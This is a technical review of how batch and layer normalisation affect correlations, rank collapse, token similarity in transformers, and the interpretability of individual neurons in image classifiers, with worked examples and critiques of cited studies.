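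*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (Potgieter, Mouton and Davel, 2025) compares two convolutional architectures trained with and without batch normalisation, from four random starting points each. It measures sparsity and clustering, not correlation. Batch normalisation had no consistent effect on sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero. It made activations less sparse in most layers of a small network trained on MNIST, and sparser in a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. Images of the same class generally formed tighter and better separated clusters with batch normalisation. The larger networks also differed in learning rate and in accuracy (86% with batch normalisation, 79% without), so batch normalisation may not be responsible for all of the difference.

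Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, measured correlation but did not include a network without normalisation. They compared ordinary batch normalisation with a variant that also reshapes each coordinate's distribution towards a normal distribution and adds noise during training. In each layer of a 34-layer image classifier, they computed the correlation and mutual information of ten pairs of channels. Mutual information measures any dependence between two variables, whereas correlation measures only linear dependence. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of 0, even though $x$ determines $x^2$. For two normally distributed coordinates with correlation $r$, the mutual information is at least $\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1-r^2}$, and it equals this minimum when their joint distribution is also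 normal.

The channels were more independent in the networks with the variant. This suggests that ordinary batch normalisation leaves dependence that another layer can reduce, but ten pairs are a small sample of the thousands in each layer. The mutual information estimate also used bins of equal width, which suit normally distributed values. Eftekhari and Papyan found that activations under ordinary batch normalisation drift away from a normal distribution during training, so the estimate may not be equally accurate for both networks.

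*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) tests how correlated features affect a classifier trained on them. It trains a single linear layer for 30 epochs on the output vectors of four frozen models of internet traffic, with batch normalisation, decorrelation or whitening between the models and the layer. The paper concludes that decorrelation consistently improves the F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) the most, but in its table decorrelation was the sole best option in only six of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The largest effect was on the model NetMamba, whose score on one dataset rose by 0.129 with batch normalisation, 0.228 with whitening and 0.350 with decorrelation.

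A linear classifier could absorb any of these three operations into its weights once their statistics are fixed, so the gains must come from differences in training over those 30 epochs. Correlated features likewise do not limit what a linear probe can represent, but they can slow its training, and a researcher who stops too early may wrongly conclude that a property is missing.

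## Similarity between inputs and between tokens as depth grows

Although batch normalisation doesn't change the strength of correlations between coordinates, it can change the cosines between inputs, and these changes add up over dozens of layers. Most of the theory concerns untrained networks with random weights, and there is less evidence from trained networks.

### Rank collapse

Without normalisation, a deep random network makes its inputs more and more alike. Each layer multiplies the activation vectors by a random matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. Over many layers this stretching compounds until one direction dominates and every input lies almost entirely along it. Every row in the table of activation vectors is then nearly a multiple of the same row, so the table's rank is close to one, which researchers call rank collapse. Daneshmand and colleagues found that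 two orthogonal inputs to a network 32 coordinates wide became almost aligned in the deep layers.

Greater width slows this kind of collapse, because a very wide random matrix nearly preserves angles. ReLU causes collapse at any width because its outputs are never negative, so all activation vectors point partly in the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). In an infinitely wide network, two orthogonal inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one random ReLU layer, and then 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next four.

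### How batch normalisation separates inputs

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that batch normalisation reverses this trend in a simplified network. Every layer has $d$ coordinates, the batch has $n\le d$ inputs, and the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. There is no nonlinearity. Batch normalisation divides each coordinate by its size over the batch, without first subtracting the mean. With the inputs as the columns of $H_\ell$ (so the earlier example table is transposed), one layer computes

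$$H_{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathrm{BN}(W_\ell H_\ell),\qquad \mathrm{BN}(M)=\mathrm{diag}(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$$

An example with two inputs shows why this pushes inputs apart. Suppose they have equal length and a cosine of 0.8. Their common part then makes up 90% of their total squared size, and their difference makes up the other 10%. The random weights give each new coordinate its own mixture of the two. The common part dominates most coordinates, but in a few it happens to get a small weight, so those coordinates are small and consist mostly of the difference. Dividing every coordinate by its own size makes these few count as much as the others. In an infinitely wide network, this raises the difference's share from 10% to 25% in one layer, and the cosine falls to 0.50. Over the next three layers, the cosine falls to 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07.

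For larger batches, Daneshmand and colleagues measure how far the inputs are from being orthogonal with the orthogonality gap:

$$V(H)=\left\|\frac{H^\top H}{\|H\|_F^2}-\frac{I_n}{n}\right\|_F$$

Here $H^\top H$ is the Gram matrix, $I_n$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 when the inputs are orthogonal and equally long. It is largest when they all lie on one line, where it equals $\sqrt{1-1/n}$, or 0.87 for four inputs. The theorem bounds its expected value:

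$$\mathbb{E}\,[V(H_{\ell+1})]\le 2\left(1-\tfrac23 a\right)^{\ell}+\frac{3n}{a\sqrt d}$$

The first term shrinks exponentially with depth, while the second does not depend on depth and shrinks only in a wider network. The number $a$ comes from the assumption that the smallest singular value of $H$ is at least $a$ in every layer. That singular value is zero when one input's vector is a linear combination of the others, so the assumption requires these vectors to stay linearly independent by some margin.

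### What the bound guarantees

For four inputs, $a=0.3$ and a depth of 20, the first term is 0.02. In a network a million coordinates wide, the second term is 0.04, so the expected gap is at most about 0.06. At a more realistic width of 1,000, the second term alone is 1.26, so the bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 0.87.

The theorem defines $a$ as a lower bound on the smallest singular value, but its proof uses $a$ as a lower bound on the square of that value. If the smallest singular value is only known to be at least 0.3, its square is at least 0.09, and the bound for the million-wide network rises from 0.06 to 0.71. The guaranteed decay is still exponential in depth, but much slower.

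In experiments, the gaps were far smaller than either version guarantees. Daneshmand and colleagues found that the gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a constant, which was a few hundredths or less at widths up to a few hundred. The constant scaled as the width to the power −0.46, close to the −0.5 in the bound. They also tested the assumption about singular values by checking whether the smallest one stayed above a tenth of its starting value for 1,000 layers, using batches of up to 40 inputs. It did so reliably only when the width grew roughly with the square of the batch size. A convolutional layer has a row for every position in every image, and so usually has far more rows than channels, which means the theorem does not apply to it in that form.

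The vectors in a batch can be exactly orthogonal only if batch normalisation leaves out the mean subtraction. With the subtraction, the vectors sum to zero, and $n$ vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.33 for four inputs. This average approaches zero as the batch grows, and Daneshmand and colleagues think the difference has no qualitative effect on the network.

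The theorem is about the Gram matrix of inputs, so the coordinates can still be strongly correlated. For example, if four orthogonal inputs enter one more wide random layer, the correlation between two of its coordinates across those inputs has an average absolute value of 0.5.

When all the cosines in a deep layer are close to 0 (near-orthogonality), they no longer show which inputs were similar at the start. The same is true when they are all close to 1 (collapse). Whitening a small dataset also loses this information, but this theorem concerns an untrained network.

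Separating inputs also makes training harder. A network that turns nearly identical inputs into orthogonal vectors must be very sensitive to small changes. This is consistent with the finding in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) that batch normalisation makes gradients explode with depth at initialisation. A large $\epsilon$, which weakens the normalisation, can prevent the explosion.

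### Training from an orthogonal start

Daneshmand and colleagues suspected that rank collapse slows the training of very deep networks. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with 800 units per layer. Deeper networks began with larger orthogonality gaps and had a higher training loss after 30 epochs. In a 20-layer network, the gap and the loss fell together during training. They interpret this to mean that gradient descent has to separate the inputs' representations before the network can classify them.

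To test this, they chose starting weights that make the inputs nearly orthogonal without any normalisation layer. They pass a large batch through the network and set the weights one layer at a time. If the layer's input has the singular value decomposition $H=U\Sigma V^\top$, the weights are

$$W=\frac{1}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F}\,V'\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,U^\top$$

where $V'$ is a square orthogonal matrix cut from $V$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ shrinks the strongest patterns in the batch relative to the weakest. With these weights, the slowdown with depth largely disappeared. In convolutional networks the results were mixed: the new start sped up training with 80 layers and slowed it down with 20.

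The experiment shows that a network can get at least some of the benefit of batch normalisation from its starting weights alone. The experiment is weaker evidence that orthogonality is the cause, because the new weights also control the size of the activations. The comparison networks used Xavier initialisation, under which each ReLU layer roughly halves the mean squared activation, so almost no signal remains after 70 layers. The new weights reset the overall size of the activations at every layer, which could speed up training whether or not the inputs are orthogonal.

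Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, give a reason to suspect that the size of the signal matters more than its rank. They reran the code of a 2020 paper by Daneshmand and others, which had suggested that a network must start with high-rank representations to reach a low training error. They changed only the variance of the starting weights, from PyTorch's default to He initialisation, which compensates for ReLU halving the signal's mean square. A network without batch normalisation then reached high training accuracy from a low-rank start. They conclude that the success of batch normalisation does not come from the high rank it produces at initialisation.

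### Non-linear activations and layer normalisation

Layer normalisation cannot stop rank collapse in a linear network. It multiplies each activation vector by a single number, which doesn't change the vector's direction and only scales the next linear layer's output by the same number. Its mean subtraction removes one direction from every vector, but the remaining directions still collapse.

With a non-linear activation the outcome can be different. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, analyse fully connected networks with Gaussian weights and infinite width, in which layer normalisation follows the activation. Let $c$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two inputs. They prove that every layer shrinks $c/(1-c)$ by at least a factor $\beta$, so that all inputs without exact duplicates or other linear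 dependence become orthogonal in the end. The factor depends on how non-linear the activation is:

$$\beta = 2-\frac{c_1^2}{\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the activation's variance that a straight line explains when the input is normally distributed. The $c_k$ are the activation's coefficients in a series of polynomials, and $c_1$ is the coefficient of the linear polynomial. A linear activation has $\beta=1$ and makes no progress. ReLU has $\beta=1.27$.

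The table shows the cosine similarity between two inputs, starting at 0.80, through five layers of an infinitely wide random network. The values are calculated from the formulas in the two theories.

| Each layer consists of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ReLU | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Random weights, ReLU, layer normalisation | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
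| Random weights, batch normalisation without mean subtraction (batch of two) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The first two rows differ because of the mean subtraction. ReLU gives every vector a positive component along the uniform direction, and layer normalisation removes it. In very wide random networks this component is the same for every input, so subtracting a constant from the activation function can also remove it. Joudaki and colleagues tried this, and the inputs still became orthogonal. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) describes the same problem in residual networks: each ReLU layer adds a positive mean to the running sum, which either makes the output blow up or leaves the features with little diversity. Subtracting the mean inside each branch removes the problem.

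The order of operations therefore matters. In a wide random network, the outputs of a linear layer already average zero over the coordinates, so layer normalisation placed between the linear layer and ReLU has no mean to remove. It only rescales, and the cosines rise as in the first row of the table. Joudaki and colleagues confirm that changing the order can leave the Gram matrix far from the identity.

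This may help explain why layer normalisation has done worse in experiments. Daneshmand and colleagues cite a comparison by Lubana, Dick and Tanaka (2021), in which layer normalisation did not necessarily make the outputs of deep networks orthogonal. Lubana and colleagues relate this to group size in group normalisation, which computes its statistics within one input over a group of channels. They found that activations for different inputs become harder to tell apart as groups grow, and layer normalisation is the extreme case, with all channels in one group.

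Batch normalisation combined with ReLU also stops short of orthogonality. Daneshmand and colleagues observed that the gap still fell with depth in ReLU networks, but towards a constant, while with odd activation functions such as tanh it behaved as in the linear theorem. Nachum and colleagues separated the contributions of the components at initialisation:

- ReLU raises the rank. A linear layer can never do this, but with enough ReLU neurons a random layer makes the vectors of any batch linearly independent, provided no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin.
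- Mean subtraction alone, in a linear network, changes the representation only at the first layer. After that the mean is already zero and stays zero.
- Mean subtraction with ReLU but without rescaling makes the whole batch collapse into a tight cluster, except for one input, which ends up far away and at a right angle to the others.
- With all the components in place, the typical angle between two inputs after 30 layers is about 75 degrees. Without mean subtraction it is about 60 degrees.

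The lone input in the third case is usually the one with the largest norm. It lies far from the rest and so pulls the batch mean slightly away from the cluster. When a random neuron puts the lone input above the mean, most of the cluster falls below the mean, so ReLU keeps the lone input and sets most of the cluster to zero. When a neuron puts the lone input below the mean, ReLU sets it to zero and keeps the cluster, whose values are only slightly above the mean. Layer by layer, the cluster tightens and shrinks towards zero. In the limiting configuration for a batch of $n$, the lone input has $n-1$ times the norm of each other input. Nachum and colleagues saw this pattern in every batch they tried. They prove that it emerges in a simplified model and that, once formed, it is stable under Gaussian weights.

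The 75-degree angle in the complete network is close to the 71 degrees that a single wide ReLU layer leaves between two orthogonal inputs. Rescaling thus seems to undo most of the collapse at each layer, and ReLU then makes the inputs partly similar again.

### Why attention makes tokens alike

In transformers, attention is a further source of collapse, acting on the tokens within one text. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens it attends to, then applies a linear map. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the averaging draws the vectors together. If two tokens each give weight 0.7 to themselves and 0.3 to the other, the averaging in one layer reduces the difference between them to 40% of its original size, and five layers reduce it to 1%. *Attention that does not Explain Away* (2020) gives a similar example with two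 clusters of tokens, and notes that the residual connection counteracts the effect by pulling each token back towards its original position.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that a network made only of attention layers collapses in this way, and hypothesised that layer normalisation does nothing to prevent it. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the hypothesis holds for some weights but not in general.

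They measure similarity by $\mu(X)$, the distance of the token vectors from their common average (the square root of the summed squared distances). Without normalisation, and provided the weights stay bounded, they prove that after $t$ attention layers

$$\mu(X^{(t)})\le C\,(1-\varepsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it can attend to. The radius $r$ is the number of layers that information from the best-placed token needs to reach all the others. In a GPT-style model every token can attend to the first one directly, so $r=1$. If tokens can attend only to their neighbours, $r$ is larger and the bound falls more slowly.

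Wu and colleagues then add layer normalisation without mean subtraction (RMSNorm without a gain). If the value matrices (the linear maps that follow the averaging) are orthogonal, tokens still converge to a single point exponentially fast, under mild conditions on their starting positions. This is because an orthogonal matrix rotates all the tokens together, which doesn't counteract the averaging.

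Other value matrices can keep tokens from converging. The paper's smallest example has two tokens in two dimensions. The first attends only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,\,wx_1+x_2)$. With $w=2$, suppose the first token is at $(0,1)$ and the second at $(-0.5,-0.87)$. Their average is $(-0.25,0.07)$, which the value matrix turns into $(-0.25,-0.43)$. Rescaling this to length 1 returns the second token to its starting position, so the tokens stay 150 degrees apart at every layer.

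Without rescaling, the second token is now only half as long as the first, so the first has more influence on the next average. The second token moves to $(-0.13,0.03)$, $(-0.06,0.39)$ and $(-0.03,0.63)$, and eventually joins the first at $(0,1)$. In this example the value matrix, not layer normalisation, pushes the tokens apart. Layer normalisation keeps the second token's vector long enough for that push to work at every layer.

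Wu and colleagues generalise the example by showing that, for suitable weights, the tokens have stable or partly stable resting positions of every rank from one to full, and that tokens from a substantial set of starting positions never collapse to rank one. This proves that layer normalisation can prevent collapse, but not that training produces such weights. In their simulations, only a fairly small range of starting positions led to any particular resting position. The theory also leaves out residual connections and feed-forward layers.

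### Post-norm and pre-norm

The placement of the normalisation affects how fast tokens converge. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, treat depth as continuous time and follow only the direction $\theta_j$ of each token's vector in the residual stream. If $A_j$ is the output of attention for token $j$, and $P_{\theta_j}$ keeps only the part of it perpendicular to the token's direction, then

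$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{s_j}\,P_{\theta_j}A_j$$

The factor $s_j$ is 1 under post-norm. Under pre-norm, it is the length of the token's vector in the residual stream, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

With query, key and value matrices all equal to the identity, tokens converge to a single direction under both post-norm and pre-norm, although the guarantee for pre-norm requires attention that is sharp enough relative to the number of tokens. Once the tokens are close together, $1-\cos$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$ under post-norm and $1/t^2$ under pre-norm. Between layers 10 and 20, it therefore shrinks by a factor of about 500 million under post-norm and 4 under pre-norm.

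Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, has the same slow rate as pre-norm in late layers but moves tokens further in early ones. Karagodin and colleagues therefore consider it particularly effective. Consistent with this analysis, in simulations with random weights and 512 coordinates, Peri-LN moved tokens faster at first, and post-norm collapsed them sooner than pre-norm or Peri-LN did.

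Pre-norm delays collapse by making late layers change their input less. Karagodin and colleagues connect this to the "curse of depth", the finding that deep layers of large language models change their input so little that removing some of them barely reduces performance. The theory leaves out feed-forward layers, and its main results assume value matrices equal to the identity, which favour clustering. It predicts that the length of vectors in the residual stream grows in proportion to depth, whereas in networks with random weights it grows with the square root of depth. Karagodin and colleagues train no model, so their results do not show how fast tokens converge in a trained one.

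### Evidence from trained networks

Joudaki and colleagues prove one result that holds for any weights, before, during or after training. It concerns a quantity they call isometry, which they compute from the Gram matrix $G$ of $n$ inputs:

$$\mathcal I(G)=\frac{\det(G)^{1/n}}{\mathrm{tr}(G)/n}$$

Isometry is 1 when the inputs are orthogonal and equally long, and 0 when they are linearly dependent. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length multiplies isometry by at least $1+\mathrm{Var}/\mathrm{mean}^2$, where the variance and mean are those of the original lengths. In a 10-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10, the layer normalisation steps maintained or raised isometry both before and after training. In the last six layers of a trained GPT-2, layer normalisation also raised the isometry between tokens.

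Isometry can increase in this way even when the angles between the vectors stay the same. Inputs A and D of the example table, (2, 1, 3) and (8, 4, 0), have an isometry of 0.57. Rescaling them to equal length raises it to 0.80, but the cosine between them is 0.60 before and after. The theorem also leaves out mean subtraction, which can lower isometry. Inputs A and C become identical once layer normalisation subtracts their means, so their isometry drops to zero. Joudaki and colleagues acknowledge that the learned gains in GPT-2 complicate the measurement further.

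Wu and colleagues removed components from BERT, a language model in which every token can attend to every other, and tested the resulting transformers on 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. With attention alone, $\mu$ fell towards zero exponentially in both the trained and the randomly initialised versions. Adding only layer normalisation to the random version kept $\mu$ well above zero. In the trained version, layer normalisation helped to prevent collapse in combination with the other components. Residual connections without normalisation made $\mu$ unstable in deep layers. Since $\mu$ is a distance, it also falls when all the vectors get shorter, so some of the decline without normalisation may be due to shrinkage rather than a change in direction.

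They also followed tokens through complete, trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models. In all four, the matrix of token vectors kept its full rank at every layer, and its smallest singular value stayed well above zero. However, the average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth, so the tokens gathered in a narrow region without merging. The result fits the claim that complete transformers avoid rank collapse, but it does not isolate the effect of layer normalisation, because the models have no matched versions trained without it.

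*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) found several groups of tokens pointing in similar directions in a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The groups persisted in the deeper layers even with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. The experiment constrained the model's weight matrices to fit the paper's theory, but GPT-2 showed similar clusters without that constraint.

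In image classifiers, too, training works against the uniform separation that batch normalisation produces at initialisation. Image representations that are nearly orthogonal and equally long are about equally far apart, but Potgieter and colleagues found tight class clusters in their networks with batch normalisation.

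## Whether normalisation turns structure away from single neurons

A network could give each property its own neuron or spread it over hundreds of neurons without changing the angles or distances between activation vectors. This choice matters to researchers who interpret networks one neuron at a time. Two well-known studies of image classifiers found that neurons match human concepts or classes less closely in networks with batch normalisation, and one suggested that normalisation lets a network rotate its axes.

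### What a rotation preserves

A rotation multiplies every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one for which $Q^\top Q=I$. Inner products stay the same, because

$$(Qx)^\top(Qy)=x^\top Q^\top Q\,y=x^\top y$$

All lengths, angles and distances therefore stay the same too, and so does the Gram matrix. Single coordinates change. Suppose that one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars, and rotate their plane by 45 degrees:

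| Photograph | Before (neuron 1, neuron 2) | After (neuron 1, neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Dog and car | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the rotation, neuron 2 responds to both dogs and cars, and neuron 1 outputs 0 when a photograph contains both or neither. A linear probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) still returns 1 for every photograph with a dog and 0 for the others. The next layer's output also stays the same if its weights $W$ are replaced with $WQ^\top$. In a layer with 256 neurons, a random rotation makes each new neuron a mixture of all 256 old ones.

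ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so applying a rotation $Q$ between a linear layer and its ReLU generally differs from applying it after the ReLU ($\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx) \neq Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$). This can lead training to favour some axes over others, but those axes will not necessarily match human concepts.

### Scoring neurons against human concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to count readable neurons automatically. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then treated each channel of a convolutional layer as if it were a detector for each concept:

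1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either.

The score is the intersection over union. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both sets, the score is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts it had detectors for. A channel that responds to something outside the list of concepts gets no credit.

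Human raters checked the automatic labels in AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters had found 194 of the 256 channels interpretable. For these channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

The rotation test used the same last layer. A random rotation of the activation space cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If readable directions were everywhere in the space, the rotation would have left about as many readable neurons as before. The original neuron axes therefore matched concepts better than random directions did, although the rotation preserved all the information.

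In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining.

### Fewer detectors with batch normalisation

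Bau and colleagues also trained variants of the scene-recognition AlexNet. Adding batch normalisation to every convolutional layer raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of detectors. The paper gives the counts only in a bar chart. Three repeat runs from different random starting weights had similar counts to each other, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reduction. However, the comparison includes only one network with batch normalisation, in one architecture.

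Bau and colleagues' intuition for the loss was that batch normalisation "whitens" each layer's activations, which smooths out differences in scale and lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. They suggested that this might have an effect similar to that of their random rotations.

The arithmetic of the layer cannot have this effect. Standardisation multiplies each coordinate by a positive number and adds a constant, without mixing coordinates. Inserting it into a trained network, with fixed statistics, would change a channel's values from $x$ to $ax+b$, with $a>0$, and the threshold for its top 0.5% from $T$ to $aT+b$. The same pixels would exceed the threshold, so every channel would keep its score for every concept. A learned gain could change the scores only if it were negative, which would turn the channel's lowest values into its highest, or zero, which would make the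 channel's output constant.

Any effect must therefore come through training, and the conjecture's reason for expecting one is weak. Only white data have the same variance along every axis after any rotation, and batch normalisation does not whiten. Take two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, their variances are 1.5 and 0.5. Batch normalisation would rescale both to 1, so the result is no longer just a rotation of the original data. The learned gains could restore the variances of 1.5 and 0.5, but ReLU would still treat the new axes differently from the old ones. Training with batch normalisation could still lead to more mixed neurons.

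One could test the conjecture directly by searching for a rotation of the batch-normalised network's activations that brings the missing detectors back. Such a rotation should exist if the network has learned the same concepts as one without batch normalisation, only along rotated axes. If there is none, the network has learned something different. Bau and colleagues do not report such a search.

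The comparison of architectures by Zhou and colleagues also shows that networks with batch normalisation can still have many readable neurons. Ranked from most to fewest detected concepts, the networks are ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The first two use batch normalisation throughout, while the standard versions of the other three do not. The comparison is not controlled, because ResNet and DenseNet are also much deeper and have wider final layers. Width alone matters, since tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy. VGG had the most detected concepts as a share of all channels in the layer.

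### Class selectivity and ablation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how much a network depends on its neurons. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, four times each. They then set more and more channels to zero (ablation), in ten random orders, and recorded how accuracy fell. Networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation.

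They also measured how strongly each channel favours one class. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the channel's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ for its mean activation across all the other classes, the selectivity index is

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

The index is 1 for a channel that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. Many channels were highly selective in the networks without batch normalisation, and selectivity was substantially lower in the networks with it. But the mutual information between a channel's activation and the class was higher with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation favours channels that carry information about several classes over channels with concentrated class information.

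A channel can be less selective for any one class and still carry more information about the class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A channel that fires only for frogs has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. A channel that fires equally for all six animals, and never for vehicles, has a selectivity of 0.29 but carries 0.97 bits, and it is easy to interpret as an animal detector. Lower class selectivity therefore does not by itself mean that neurons have become harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues make clear that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

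Unlike the score in Network Dissection, the index also depends on a channel's baseline. A channel with a mean activation of 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. If both means rise by 2, the index drops to 0.25, although the difference between them is unchanged. Batch normalisation shifts each channel's activations relative to ReLU's threshold, and an upward shift raises the baseline. This alone could cause some of the drop in selectivity. However, the rise in mutual information suggests that the networks differ in more than their baselines.

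The ablation result also has two readings. A network can survive the loss of a channel because it spreads each property thinly over many channels, or because several channels have much the same content. In the second case, each channel might be easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues note that a network could similarly withstand dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, by keeping copies. They found that dropout protected networks against ablation only up to about the fraction of neurons removed in training. For batch normalisation, they ablated individual channels but did not test random directions.

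More selective neurons were not more important to the networks. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues therefore warn that explanations based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

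*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cautions against drawing too much from experiments that remove neurons from a trained network. Such experiments cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn, and overlap between neurons can hide a neuron's role. The paper also cites a replication that agreed with the result for single neurons but found selectivity beneficial when many neurons were removed cumulatively.

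### What sparsity and clustering add

Batch normalisation may make neurons less selective by reducing sparsity. If a neuron's values before ReLU are spread symmetrically around their mean, half of them are positive after standardisation, so the neuron fires on half its inputs unless a negative learned bias makes it fire less. Without normalisation, a neuron could more easily fire for only a few inputs.

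Normalisation does not turn structure away from single neurons in general, since Potgieter and colleagues found that it had opposite effects on sparsity in their MNIST network and their CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16. They measured sparsity by counting exact zeros after ReLU on 5,000 training images. Channels within a layer were similarly sparse, so the averages are not the result of a few extreme channels. The two networks differ in dataset, depth (four convolutional layers against 13) and training algorithm, any of which could explain the reversal.

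Sparsity is relevant here because it depends on the axes. Randomly rotating activations that contain many exact zeros would leave almost no zeros. The study's other measurement was the clustering of images by class. Potgieter and colleagues averaged each channel over positions, scaled each image's vector to length 1, and computed the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters to the distance between their centres. Rotation does not change these distances, so the tighter clusters they found with batch normalisation, in most layers of both networks, are not evidence about whether single neurons are readable.

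The MNIST networks allow a closer comparison than the VGG-16 networks because they used the same learning rate with and without batch normalisation and reached almost the same test accuracy (99.20% with it and 99.15% without).

### Rotating the axes onto concepts

If whitening leaves the rotation free, a designer can choose the rotation to make neurons easier to read. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built a layer that does this and used it to replace a batch normalisation layer. The designer first picks some concepts, such as "airplane" and "bed", and collects example images of each. The layer then works as follows:

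1. It subtracts the mean activation vector and whitens the result, using the approximate method of IterNorm.
2. It multiplies the whitened vector by a rotation matrix $Q^\top$, so that coordinate $j$ of the output measures the activation along a chosen axis $q_j$.
3. During training, the example images determine the axes. If $m_j$ is the average whitened activation vector for concept $j$, the method looks for perpendicular axes of length 1 that make $\sum_j q_j^\top m_j$ as large as possible. (For convolutional layers, it first summarises each activation map in a single number.)
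4. Training alternates between the two goals. For 20 minibatches the network learns its ordinary task with the axes fixed, and then the axes take one step towards the concepts with the other weights fixed.

The rotation in the second step does not undo the whitening in the first, because white data stay white under any rotation. The concept images can come from a separate dataset and need no labels for the main task.

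Chen and colleagues started from four trained scene classifiers, replaced one batch normalisation layer in each, and trained for one more epoch. Accuracy on 365 scene categories changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. A network can therefore work about as well with axes a designer chose as with the ones it learned.

To measure how well the layer separates concepts, they divided the average cosine between images of different concepts by the average cosine between images of the same concept. For seven concepts in the 16th layer of a ResNet-18, this ratio was 0.94 with batch normalisation and 0.35 with concept whitening. Before the division, the cosine between images of different concepts averaged about 0.74 with batch normalisation and 0.05 with concept whitening. They also plotted the correlations between coordinates, which were still relatively strong after batch normalisation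 and close to zero after concept whitening.

The lower cosines may be due to the mean as well as to decorrelation. Batch normalisation has a learned bias that can add a shared offset back to every vector, which raises all cosines, whereas the concept whitening layer has no such bias. Training each axis to classify its own concept did not have the same effect by itself. The ratio was still 0.85 in a network with batch normalisation and an extra loss for this classification.

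Chen and colleagues then tested how well each axis ranks images of its concept above images of 79 other concepts. The new axes generally did better than both the original network's best single channel and the directions that linear classifiers had found in it. This bears on the rotation conjecture, because if batch normalisation had only rotated clean concept axes away from the neurons, a linear classifier should have been able to find them. But the comparison put the classifiers at some disadvantage, because they were trained to distinguish each concept from random scene images, not from the other concepts.

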